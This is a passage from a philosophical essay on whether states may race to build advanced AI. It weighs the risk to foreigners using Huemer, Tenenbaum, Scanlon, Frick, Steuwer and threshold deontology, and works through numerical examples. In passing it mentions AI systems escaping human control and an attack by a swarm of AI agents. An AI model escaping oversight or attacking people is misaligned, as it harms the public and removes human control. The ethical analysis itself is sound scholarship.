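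On this test, it matters how carefully a state races. Smith discusses the risk that building materials give off dangerous levels of radon, a radioactive gas. A high reading would need a special explanation if inspectors had thoroughly tested the materials and passed them, but not if people knew only that levels are usually low. Similarly, an AI system's escape would be baffling if its developers understood it well and had tested it for months. But if they had cut the tests short to beat a rival, people would say it was bound to happen sooner or later. So a race can violate people's rights by making a disaster less surprising, whatever its exact probability.

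A proponent of racing might answer that human extinction would require a long chain of surprising failures. That is a fair reply about extinction, but less convincing about smaller disasters, such as another attack like the one by OpenAI's swarm of agents.

**Permitting risks that benefit everyone.** Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also drive, take buses or eat food that came by lorry. If everyone imposes similar risks and shares in the benefits, nobody seems to have much of a complaint. The Amish are a harder case because they reject modern transport. Oberdiek responds by considering all activities with the same risks and benefits as driving. Amish farmers surely take part in some of these, so they benefit from the general permission even though they don't drive. Simons finds this promising, but worries that it relies on total benefits, when Oberdiek wanted to justify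 a risk to each person affected.

Racing does badly on this test because the risk is not mutual. Kenya does nothing that threatens Americans with a 1% chance of death. The benefits may not be mutual either, because in the example racing makes each citizen safer and each foreigner less safe. Oberdiek's argument doesn't help, since a Kenyan gains nothing from a general permission to run a 1% risk of killing everyone, which only a few states could ever use. Racing states might try to fix this by sharing medicines and cheaper technology, but whether that would be enough depends on what each person can reasonably object to.

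### Separate risks that add up

Constraints are easiest to understand when an agent knows what will happen, as the judge in Foot's example knows that the man he is framing will die. A government in an AI race knows only that it might kill people, so it needs to know whether a constraint against killing applies to acts that might kill.

Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem with the case of a skier who is about to kill several people, perhaps deliberately and perhaps not. Suppose that shooting him is permissible only if he means to kill them. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules for such cases:

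1. The act is forbidden if there is any chance that it breaks the constraint. This rules out nearly everything, since hardly anything is certain.
2. The act is forbidden only if it is certain to break the constraint. The constraint then almost never applies.
3. The act is forbidden if the chance is above some cut-off.

The cut-off leads to a paradox. Suppose the cut-off is 10%, and two acts each have an independent 9% chance of killing an innocent person. Each is permissible if it does enough good. But doing both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. Huemer finds it hard to believe that two acts could each be right, whether or not the agent does the other, and yet be wrong together. He also points out that any criminal justice system would fail the test, since a country that holds millions of trials is almost certain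 to punish someone innocent.

One way to avoid this problem is to apply the cut-off to each possible victim separately, so that risks to different people do not add up. Huemer illustrates the consequences with Joe, a soldier fighting a just war who has three ways to end it. Each would save many more lives than it would take. The cut-off is again 10%.

| Joe's tactic | Chance that innocent people die | Expected innocent deaths | Risk to each innocent person |
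|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 | 10.1% |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all civilians or all combatants | 10% | 50 | 10% |
| Fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random | 100% | 1 million | 10% |

The rule forbids only the first tactic, because only that tactic puts anyone above the cut-off. So if Joe had to choose between shooting one man and destroying a city, the rule would require him to destroy the city. A state in an AI race would make the same mistake if it relied on such a rule and considered only the small risk to each foreigner and not how many foreigners there are.

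Huemer recommends giving constraints great but not infinite weight, and multiplying that weight by the probability of breaking them. Suppose that killing one person is justified only if it saves five. Then exposing a thousand people to a one in a thousand risk of death is also justified only if it saves five. In the milder version of the earlier example, about 1.2 foreigners die for each citizen saved, so a government would have to count each citizen as almost six foreigners to justify racing on these terms. Uncertainty by itself therefore does little to excuse racing, because the small probability of killing each person is offset by the number exposed.

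Tenenbaum rejects multiplying a harm by its probability. He argues that this makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of something as possible, which people who believe in constraints are not doing. In his view, killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act with different rules, and probability alone does not separate them. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a man might be more likely to die as his passenger than if Tenenbaum fired at him from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him.

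Tenenbaum also accepts a result that Huemer finds paradoxical. Suppose a man takes his dog to work, and one of his colleagues, he doesn't know which, is severely allergic to dogs. She would be in danger only if she got stuck in a lift with the dog, so the risk is trivial. Then he becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but he now seriously endangers her. Tenenbaum thinks bringing the dog every day is a different act from bringing it once, and can be wrong even if any single ride would be fine.

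If a state's companies train 100 models, each with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the total risk is almost 1%. The government may be able to defend the risk from any one model as trivial, but on this reply it has to defend its policy of racing. Tenenbaum adds that when there is no point in doing something only once, the wrongness of the whole series can make each act in it wrong. Nobody wins an AI race by training a single model, so if the race is wrong, even its safer steps may be wrong.

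Proponents of racing can find some support in Tenenbaum too. He thinks that setting up criminal courts differs in kind from convicting a particular defendant, so a country may have courts even though it knows they will sometimes convict innocent people. A government might say the same of its AI policy. But courts protect the population they put at risk, and racing may not. Tenenbaum also has no precise test for when a series of acts becomes a different kind of undertaking, and a government would be tempted to choose whichever description suited it.

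Tenenbaum imagines a man who charges children to pet his llama and knows that it doesn't spit. The man then learns that one child has an allergy, and that llama spit would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. Tenenbaum thinks the man can no longer claim to know that the llama won't spit, although his evidence is the same. Similarly, tests that would entitle a company to claim it knows a photo editor is safe may not entitle it to claim the same about a system that could escape human control.

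Lee-Stronach does not think the paradox is a reason to give up strict constraints. *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that theories that judge each risky act purely on its own cannot avoid the paradox, but argues that some other absolutist theories can.

### Who can agree to the risk

Consent often makes a risk acceptable. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds, but would not wrong a patient who understood the danger and agreed to it.

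Citizens of a democracy can authorise risks through politics. They can vote for a candidate who promises to win the AI race, protest against him, or remove him at the next election. This authorisation is weaker than a patient's consent, because some citizens voted for the other side, children could not vote, and a majority could not authorise Russian roulette on a minority. Still, citizens have a say in the decision, and their government must answer to them for it. Chinese citizens have much less say in their own government's decisions, since they cannot vote the Communist Party out of office.

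None of this applies to people abroad, just as a household's vote to keep a tiger does not bind the neighbours. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

Kenya's government might consent for its people by signing a treaty. That consent would count for more if Kenyans had elected the government and it could refuse without losing access to chips or military protection. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, while an uncontrolled AI system could kill people in every state. Requiring every country's signature to authorise the race would let one small state block a policy that made everybody safer, but without that requirement some people would face the risk without anyone having agreed to it for them. A treaty that most bystander nations had freely joined would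 be a reasonable compromise, and a state that raced within its limits would have a much better defence than one that had never sought other countries' consent.

Two United Nations bodies might represent more of the world. Kenya's vote counts as much as China's in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on security. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could never restrain either of them against its will. Most bystander nations have no seat on the Council at any given time, and Taiwan has no seat in the UN.

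The talks between the United States and China in 2026 included even fewer of the people at risk. The pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions and the channel for reporting AI incidents could both make bystanders safer. But bystanders would still not have consented to the risk, just as pedestrians do not consent to a car race through their town when the drivers agree to slow down at the crossings. The two sides did not put the pledge in writing, so other countries would also find it hard to hold either of them to it.

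Racing states could let bystanders raise objections without giving each of them a veto. They could send incident reports to other governments as well as to each other, publish their estimates of the risk, and let foreign inspectors examine their most dangerous systems. Kenya would then at least know what its people were facing, and could object before the danger arrived.

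## Whether small risks to billions of foreigners can be justified to each of them

No government could get the consent of eight billion people, so some philosophers ask whether anyone who bears a risk could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. This is the approach of contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of general rules that no one could reasonably reject. Under this theory, a government that wanted to justify racing to a Kenyan, for example, would need a principle that permits racing and that the Kenyan could not reasonably reject.

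### Comparing complaints one at a time

Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon lets people object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally. They may not add other people's objections to their own. On Scanlon's view, it is also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So contractualists compare the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, and choose the option for which that complaint is weakest.

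Scanlon illustrates this with Jones, who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of people watching a World Cup match. With enough viewers, their combined disappointment would outweigh Jones's agony. But each viewer would lose only about fifteen minutes of football, so Scanlon thinks we must save Jones however many people are watching.

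The usual reason for refusing to add complaints together is that nobody suffers the total. C. S. Lewis wrote that if two people sitting side by side each have a toothache, nobody in the room has a pain twice as bad. Many philosophers think utilitarians, who add up gains and losses, treat separate people as if they were parts of one big person.

### Two ways to count a risk

Jones is certainly in pain, whereas a race only might kill people. Barbara Fried points out that no harmful act is certain to cause harm at the time someone does it. Even if someone aims a gun at your head and pulls the trigger, the gun could misfire. Contractualists therefore need to decide how strong a complaint a person has about a risk, and they disagree.

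The main test case comes from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of two vaccines, and it cannot produce both. A crippling vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, with each child's fate independent of the others'.

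On the **ex ante** test, the strength of a person's complaint is the harm they face multiplied by its probability before anyone acts. If the government chooses the risky vaccine, each child can complain of at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. That is a weaker complaint than one about the certain paralysis of a leg, so on this test the government should produce the risky vaccine.

The **ex post** ("afterwards") test considers how people will have fared once the results are in. If the government produces the risky vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. Whoever that child turns out to be, death is a stronger complaint than a paralysed leg, so on this test the government should produce the crippling vaccine.

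Most people would choose the risky vaccine, and Frick argues that they are right. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose that full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for her, and the one that paralyses her leg has a value of 8, so if Ann were the only patient, a doctor who cared about her would give her the risky one. Adding a second child in the same position, or a million, does not change what is best for Ann.

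Aaron James, another defender of the ex ante test, uses the example of ambulances. We let them break traffic rules, although they sometimes hit people, because each of us may one day need to reach a hospital quickly. James thinks the ex post test would rule out far too much, since someone's complaint about dying would always be decisive.

Scanlon's book supported the ex post test, partly because some rules look good to everyone in advance but are terrible for a few people later. For example, a rule that let doctors experiment by force on a few people chosen at random might improve everyone's prospects, since each person would probably benefit from the research and escape the experiments. Frick replies that each step of a policy must be justifiable to each person when it is taken, and that by the time the doctors begin an experiment, they know whom they are hurting.

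This reply also matters for an AI race. Even if a government could justify entering the race because the danger looked small, it could not rely on that justification if tests later showed that a particular system was much more dangerous.

Scanlon himself endorsed the ex ante test in 2013 and, Rüger notes, credited an early version of Frick's article. Rüger thinks this endorsement was a mistake. He imagines a villain locking 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of heavy glass, whose splinters would mildly disfigure the people inside. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you must save her.

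If the boxes are opaque, however, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, and on Rüger's figures each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box. On the ex ante test, you should therefore let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter whether you can see into the boxes.

In his example, a race makes it likely that terrorists will use AI to attack a city somewhere abroad. If nobody knows which city, each foreigner has only a tiny risk to complain about, so a government could weaken every complaint by not trying to find out.

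Suikkanen proposes a hybrid view that judges outcomes afterwards but counts having lived under a risk as a complaint in its own right, alongside any harm. A child paralysed by the crippling vaccine could complain both about the paralysis and about having been certain to suffer it. If complaints about risk are strong enough, these two together outweigh the complaint of a child who died after facing a risk of only 1 in 1,000. Suikkanen thinks some version of his view will fit whatever judgments about such cases turn out to be correct. This makes the view hard to refute, but it also means we have to know the right answer before we can say how much a risk should count.

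James Lenman combines the tests differently. He lets people complain after the event, but only about what the agent did given what the agent knew at the time. Someone who suffers an unlikely harm therefore has only a weak complaint, much as on the ex ante test.

### Racing on the ex ante test

In the original example, each citizen gains 1 percentage point of safety on balance (2 from averting war, minus 1 from the added risk of catastrophe), and each foreigner loses 1. A foreigner's complaint against racing is therefore just as strong as a citizen's complaint against holding back. The strength of these complaints does not depend on how many people have them, even though there are 7.85 billion foreigners and only 350 million citizens.

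Scanlon did let numbers break ties. If you can save either one person or two from the same harm and you ignore the numbers, the second person in the pair could object that you are treating her life as if it made no difference. Some other contractualists reject this argument, but if it is sound, racing is wrong when the complaints tie.

The tie depends on the exact figures, however. If racing adds *x* points to the chance that everyone dies, each citizen gains 2 − *x* and each foreigner loses *x*. Racing passes the ex ante test whenever *x* is less than 1:

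| Added chance that everyone dies | Each citizen gains | Each foreigner loses | Citizens saved on balance | Foreigners who die | Ex ante test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 point | 1 point | 3.5 million | 78.5 million | Tie |
| 0.99 points | 1.01 points | 0.99 points | 3.5 million | 77.7 million | Racing passes |
| 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 5.25 million | 39.25 million | Racing passes |

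(The numbers of people are expected values, as before.)

The size of the racing state makes no difference either. If it had only 40,000 people, about as many as Monaco, and racing added 0.5 points of risk, racing would still pass the test, even though it would save 600 of the state's people on balance and cause 41 million deaths elsewhere.

Ignoring how many people are affected can also protect foreigners. Suppose racing prevents the war and adds no risk of a global catastrophe, but makes a war in East Asia more likely, raising the risk of death for each of about 50 million South Koreans by 5 percentage points. In expectation, racing saves 7 million citizens and kills 2.5 million South Koreans. A government that only added up lives would race, but the ex ante test does not permit it, because each South Korean's risk of death rises by 5 points and each citizen's falls by only 2.

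### Whether to blame the test or the example

It is hard to believe that a state may cause 39 million deaths abroad to save 5 million of its own people. But the example may be misleading because it gives the state only two options. Contractualists compare a principle with every alternative, and the philosopher Yunmeng Cai argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less danger.

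Suppose that racing would add 0.5 points of risk and reduce the chance of war by 20 points, while a treaty with the rival would add no risk but reduce the chance of war by only 12 points. Each citizen would gain 1.2 points from the treaty and 1.5 from racing, so a citizen's complaint against the treaty is 0.3 points. A foreigner's complaint against racing is larger, at 0.5 points, so the state should sign the treaty even though its citizens would be slightly safer if it raced. Any treaty more than half as good as racing at preventing the war would be the right choice.

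But sometimes the rival will refuse to sign, and then the problem returns. Frick's own theory has a similar problem. Gareth, a miner, is trapped underground and will die unless his employers spend all their money on rescuing him. They could instead spend it on safety measures that would reduce the other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. If there are 100 other miners, the measures would save two lives in expectation, and Frick would rescue Gareth. If there are a million, they would save 20,000. Gareth still has the strongest complaint, but Frick concedes that we ought to let him die if enough other deaths are expected.

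Frick concludes that contractualism must be combined with other principles, such as concern for people's well-being. Rüger objects that a theory has little value if we have to turn to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. In the racing example, only those other principles would take the 39 million into account.

Another reply is that the simple ex ante test does not distinguish harming foreigners from failing to protect citizens. Contractualists can draw this distinction because they accept that people may object to a kind of conduct as well as to the burden it places on them. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of a rule that lets anyone shoot at other people's legs with a revolver that has five of its six chambers loaded, provided that they pay for any injuries. People would reasonably reject that rule even if the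 payments fully compensated for the injuries. A foreigner could object in the same way to a rule that lets other governments risk her life to protect their own people.

If complaints about being harmed count five times as much as complaints about not being protected, a foreigner's 0.5 points become 2.5. That is more than a citizen's 1.5, so racing can't be justified to each foreigner. But it can be justified again once the added risk falls below a third of a point. Just below that level, racing would kill about 26 million foreigners and save fewer than 6 million citizens. Giving extra weight to harm lowers the risk a state may impose on each foreigner, but the number of foreigners who bear that risk still doesn't matter.

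A better repair is to allow some adding up. Many philosophers who would save Jones from the football fans would also save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death, because they think complaints can add up if they are serious enough compared with the complaint on the other side. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, sets out a test for this based on work by Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller harm is serious enough if you would be allowed to protect yourself from it instead of saving someone else from the larger harm. You would not be allowed to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches cannot add up to outweigh a death.

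Curran thinks that tiny risks of death, like headaches, cannot add up to outweigh a much larger complaint. If a child is choking across the road, you have to cross, even though there is a very small chance that a car will hit you. The risks in the racing example are much larger, and closer in size to each other. Hardly anyone would say that a Kenyan has to accept a 1 in 200 chance of death to spare an American a 3 in 200 chance. So the foreigners' complaints can add up, and racing is not justified.

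The simple ex ante test therefore seems to be at fault. Contractualists who never add up complaints can reject racing if a good enough treaty is available to sign, or if they give enough extra weight to harm. Those who allow some adding up can reject racing even if neither condition holds, and can still hold that we should save Jones.

### When everyone lives or everyone dies

The ex post test forbids the risky vaccine, but it may not protect foreigners better from an AI catastrophe, because the two risks are structured differently. If a million children get the risky vaccine, at least one is practically certain to die. In the racing example, the added risk has a 99% chance of hurting nobody and a 1% chance of killing everybody. Philosophers call such risks correlated, because everyone's fate depends on the same event.

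Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, uses a series of cases to show what difference this makes. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is about to reach the United States. The government can stop it in a way that will cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, a leg. Or it can choose a method that gives each of 40 million Californians a 1 in 40 million chance of death. There are several such methods, and each causes one death in expectation:

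| Method | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giant roulette wheel kills exactly one Californian | 100% | 1 in 40 million chance of death | Certain death |
| A separate gun, very unlikely to fire, points at each Californian | 63% | 1 in 40 million chance of death | 63% chance of death |
| A gas will almost certainly do no damage, but might kill every Californian | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million chance of death | 1 in 40 million chance of death |

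To apply the ex post test where nobody knows how many people will die, Steuwer ranks everyone in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, then asks how likely harm is at each position. With the wheel, the person in the worst-off position is certain to be dead. With the gas, all Californians share the same fate, so the worst-off position carries no more risk than any other. The complaint against releasing the gas is then as weak on the ex post test as on the ex ante test, and on either test the government may release the gas and spare Bob's leg.

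Curran comes to a similar conclusion about AI. In her example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will save ten patients or fund research that would reduce the risk of an AI disaster in a country of 100 million people from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. But the disaster would kill either nobody or all 100 million people, so there is no possible future in which it kills 50. Curran argues that the philanthropist could not justify abandoning the patients by telling them that 50 other people would otherwise have died.

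Arthur chooses whom to help, whereas a racing state creates the danger. An added risk of 1 percentage point is also 20,000 times as large as the change Arthur could make. So foreigners have a much stronger complaint against racing than anyone has against Arthur for treating the patients. Even so, her point about correlated risks applies to racing, with strange results.

If the state holds back, there is a 20% chance that a war kills citizens, so whoever comes first in Steuwer's ranking has a 20% chance of dying in it. If the state races, whoever comes first has a 1% chance of dying in the catastrophe. Holding back therefore raises the chance of death in first place by 19 percentage points, while racing raises it by no more than 1 point anywhere in the ranking. Racing passes the ex post test easily, though it only tied on the ex ante test.

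Racing would pass the ex post test even if it added 3 points to the chance that everyone dies. The person in first place would then lose 17 points if the state held back, while people further down would lose 3 if it raced. Under this test, a government could therefore race even though this made everyone on Earth more likely to die, each citizen by 1 point and each foreigner by 3.

The test is also far too strict about harms that are almost certain. Suppose that racing carried no risk of catastrophe but was almost certain to lead to one foreigner's death, perhaps because a criminal would use AI to plan a murder. On a strict version of the ex post test, that near-certain death outweighs a 20% chance of dying in the war, so the state would have to forgo saving 7 million citizens in expectation to spare one foreigner.

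Suikkanen's hybrid doesn't seem to help. If death is the harm on both sides, the comparison depends on the complaints about risk. A citizen faces a 2-point risk of death in war if the state holds back, and a foreigner faces a 1-point risk of death if the state races, so the citizen has the stronger complaint however much weight we give to risk.

Defenders of the ex post test could try to avoid these results by treating policies with the same number of expected deaths alike. Racing would then look much worse, since in expectation it would kill 82 million people and save 7 million. But Steuwer shows that this takes away the reason for saving Jones. To object to the gas as strongly as to the wheel, we would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints, and the football fans' complaints could then be added up against Jones's.

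He also shows that the result of the ex post test can depend on who decides. Suppose polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger, and the only remedy gives each of them an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. If the state government decides for everyone, the chance that somebody dies is 63%, and the remedy may fail the test. If each county decides for itself, a county of 450,000 people has only about a 1% chance of a death, so the remedy may pass the test in every county. By the same reasoning, an alliance might have to refuse a type of AI that each of its members could separately allow, although everyone would face the same danger either way.

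Steuwer prefers a version of the ex ante test that distinguishes people who are already doomed from people who are merely unlucky. In another of his comet cases, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a particular gene. Nobody knows who that is, but that person has no chance of surviving, and so has a complaint about certain death. The person killed by the roulette wheel, by contrast, had an excellent chance of surviving.

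Steuwer's distinction lets us count the full complaint of an unidentified victim, but it gives no reason to assume that there is a victim. In the case of the dust, we know that someone will die but not who. With AI, everybody would die if anyone did, but we don't know whether anyone will. That is so even though facts that no one yet understands about how a system works may already settle whether it will escape human control.

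So neither test gives extra protection against a danger that would kill everyone at once. The case against racing has to rest on something else, such as the special seriousness of imposing a risk, the availability of safer alternatives, or the combined weight of comparable complaints.

### Whether a share of the benefits would answer the complaint

Nearly everyone an ambulance service puts at risk might also need it, but in the racing example all the benefits go to citizens. A racing state might try to make its policy more like an ambulance service by promising foreigners compensation or a share of what AI produces.

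Philosophers have discussed compensation mainly in cases such as air travel. Endörfer considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. The philosopher Rahul Kumar thinks people in Jeb's position could not reasonably reject a principle permitting air travel if it required airlines to take proper care and gave victims a claim to compensation.

Endörfer asks whether the airlines should pay for the risk or for the harm. Suppose each person under a flight path has a 1 in a million chance of such an injury, and $500,000 would fully make up for it. Paying for the harm means giving each victim $500,000, while paying for the risk means giving everyone under the flight path 50 cents and the victims nothing more. Beforehand, the two schemes are worth the same to Jeb, so on the ex ante test he could not reasonably object to getting only the 50 cents. Endörfer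 finds it callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that he has already had his 50 cents, and thinks this is a reason to prefer the ex post test.

Compensation would be a sensible way to deal with the smaller disasters that a race might cause, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a foreign country's hospitals. The racing state would need to put the money in a fund it did not control, because a state that had won a decisive advantage would be under little pressure to pay. Endörfer argues that when compensation is too expensive, the right response is usually to give up the risky activity, so the state could not simply race without a fund because of its cost.

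This approach fails for the worst disasters. Endörfer accepts that no payment can make up for death, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. He would still allow an activity that kills people if forbidding it would lead to more deaths. That might justify ambulances, but not racing, which on the original figures would kill far more people than it saved. Otherwise, he would forbid an activity that causes deaths only if it were almost certain to kill somebody, so he might allow one with a 1% chance of killing everybody.

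Foreigners would therefore need to receive their benefits before any catastrophe, and the benefits would have to be very large. To make up for a 1-percentage-point risk of death with longer lives alone, a racing state would have to lower the average foreigner's risk of dying early by 1 percentage point. That means saving 78.5 million lives, more than the roughly 60 million people who die worldwide each year. AI might eventually lead to medicines that do this, but the state could count only the lives saved by racing. If slower development would have produced the same medicines five years later, the state could count only the lives they save in those five years.

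It would also not be enough for the benefits to outweigh the risk on average, because contractualists have to justify the risk to each person. A healthy young woman in Nairobi may have sixty years of life to lose in a catastrophe and little to gain now from a better heart drug. The government could reply that contractualists consider people's general positions, and that young people can expect to grow old and need the drug. This is a fair reply if the drug will reach Nairobi at a price she can afford, but not if only wealthy foreigners will be able to buy it.

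Paying people money for the risk would be simpler. If every foreigner would accept $1,000 for a 1-percentage-point risk of death, compensation would cost $7.85 trillion, or about $22,000 for each citizen of the racing state. That price is low, since it values a life at $100,000. Many people might accept it only because they are poor, which does not make the danger to them any less serious. Taking the money also would not amount to consent, since they would face the risk either way.

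Racing also imposes its risks before most of its benefits arrive. A promise to share the profits of superintelligence is worth little if nobody can make the winner keep it, so money and medicines that reach foreigners during the race should count for much more. Even with generous sharing, foreigners could reasonably reject the race, for the reason Cai gives, if a treaty would provide much the same security and medicines with less danger.

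## How large a harm must be before national partiality gives way

Contractualists who refuse to add up different people's complaints struggle to explain what is wrong with a race that would kill 39 million foreigners in expectation and save 5 million citizens. Other philosophers can object that the race would kill more people than it saves. Many of them also think that the usual rules about whom we may favour and whom we may harm give way when enough lives are at stake. Opponents of racing use this idea to argue that a government may not put its own people first when the whole world is in danger, while proponents use it to argue that a government facing disaster need not follow the usual rules.

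### Two kinds of threshold

These claims are about different rules, as two cases from Johnson's *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (2019) show. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, learns that 10,000 people will certainly die unless she gives a million dollars, a small part of her fortune, to an efficient charity. Janik finds a bomb that is about to kill 10,001 people. He can stop it only with a device that somebody has put inside an innocent bystander, who will die if Janik takes it out. Suppose both ought to act. By acting, each saves 10,000 lives on balance.

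Claudia may normally spend her money as she likes, even if it would do more good elsewhere, but she loses that permission when 10,000 lives are at stake. The same number of lives at stake also overrides Janik's normal duty not to kill bystanders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes both changes as forms of threshold deontology. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even if they would do more good overall, and threshold deontologists add that such acts stop being wrong when the consequences of not doing them are bad enough.

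A government that favours its citizens is using a permission like Claudia's. That permission lapses at the **partiality threshold**, the point at which the burden on outsiders becomes too great. If the government also has a duty to favour its citizens, as Lazar thinks we have duties to those closest to us, that duty could lapse too. A government that endangers foreigners is subject to a constraint like Janik's. The **harm threshold** is the point at which it may harm them because nothing else would prevent a disaster. Crossing the partiality threshold counts against racing, but crossing the harm threshold can help to defend it.

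A proponent of racing who argues that the stakes are too high for ordinary morality may undermine his own case, because high stakes can remove a government's permission to favour its citizens as well as its duty not to harm foreigners. In the original example, holding back leads to 7 million expected deaths in a war, and racing leads to 78.5 million expected deaths abroad. If both numbers cross their thresholds, the government has to count everyone equally, and racing is expected to save 7 million people and kill 82 million in total.

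A defender of racing would have to argue that 7 million deaths are enough to lift a ban on killing, but that 78.5 million are not enough to end a preference for one's own people. They might reply that Claudia gives up only money, whereas a government that holds back gives up some of its citizens' lives, so its permission to favour them should be harder to lose. That is a fair point about the partiality threshold, but it doesn't help with the harm threshold, because Janik kills one person to save 10,001, while the racing state kills more people than it saves.

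### Moore's dam

The legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) summarises the view as holding that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps even obligatory, if enough people are in danger. Moore compared the constraint to a dam, an image he credited to Joseph Raz. The water can rise a long way without affecting the land below, but it spills over when it reaches the top.

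Moore thought the threshold was very high. Writing about interrogators in Israel's security service, he expected almost none of their real decisions, and perhaps none, to come near it. But the decisions of a state in an AI race could affect millions of lives, so a threshold that hardly ever matters to an individual might matter to the state every year.

Absolutists reject thresholds altogether. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and some proponents of racing think they face almost literally that choice. Most people find absolutism too hard to accept in extreme cases, but here it would not obviously be worse for the world, since racing might also destroy it.

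Threshold deontologists disagree about what the threshold measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a fixed threshold, which is the same for every wrong, from a sliding one, which rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Thomas Nagel suggested that killing an innocent person might be permissible if it were the only way to prevent about fifty deaths. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, reads this as a ratio of 50 to 1, so killing two people would have to save a hundred.

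Whether a government may race can depend on whether the threshold of fifty is a total or a ratio. Suppose a war would kill 150 million people in the two racing states, and racing would lower the chance of this war by 20 points but add 0.2 points to the chance that everyone dies. Racing then saves 30 million people in expectation and kills 16.4 million, many of them in countries the war would not have touched. If the threshold is a total of fifty deaths, or even a million, it is met and the government may race. If it is a ratio of 50 to 1, it is far from met, because racing saves fewer than two people for each one it kills.

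Samantha Brennan, whose account Cook discusses, thinks benefits count towards the threshold only if at least one beneficiary has as much at stake as the victim. On her view, no increase in income could justify killing a foreigner, however many citizens enjoyed it. Cook objects that this has odd results. Brennan would forbid removing one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs, but if doing so would also save one other person's arm, the thumbs could count. Similarly, if a race saved a single citizen's life, the gains of citizens protected only from some lesser injury might also count. Cook thinks small benefits always count a little, which seems more sensible. Extra prosperity would then add something to the case for racing, but anyone who says racing is necessary to avert a disaster has to mean something much worse than slower growth.

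The harm must also be the only way to prevent the disaster. If Janik could call a bomb disposal team, he would have no excuse for killing the bystander. A government that could get most of the same protection from a treaty has no such excuse for racing.

A constraint may still matter after it gives way. Johnson thinks we would admire Claudia for giving her money cheerfully, but would worry about Janik if he killed the bystander cheerfully. She thinks he ought to feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls "tragic-remorse", because he has done something terrible to a person who had a claim against it, even though he was right to do it. Johnson adds that reparations are often appropriate. If she is right, a government that used the harm threshold to justify racing would still owe something to the foreigners it endangered, and would have little reason to celebrate being ahead.

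### Whether every cut-off is arbitrary

If there is a threshold, it has to be somewhere. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, and Ellis argues that this commits her to four claims that cannot all be true:

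1. There is some number at which the act stops being wrong and becomes right.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Ellis thinks the number is arbitrary because the two things being weighed have nothing in common. Murder is supposed to be wrong whatever its results, while the case for committing it depends entirely on its results. He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital. We may disagree about when this is acceptable, but speed limits exist to prevent death and injury, so we know what to compare.

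One reply is that a wise person can judge where the line falls. Ellis dismisses this as "bluff and rhetoric" unless someone can say what the wise person is judging. Another reply is that the line is vague, like the one between red and orange. But people agree about which colours are clearly red, whereas saying that murder becomes right somewhere between 50 and 60 lives saved is as arbitrary as saying that it becomes right at 57.

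Cook accepts that the two kinds of reason have no common measure, but thinks that ordinary moral judgments can still settle the matter. He replaces the single cut-off with a range. Below it you must not kill, within it you may do either, and above it you must kill. He would find the range by carefully studying people's judgments and taking some sort of average. Ellis had already argued that agreement proves nothing, because we must be able to criticise the morality of our own group. Cook answers that people can still criticise it, and that the range would move as they changed their minds.

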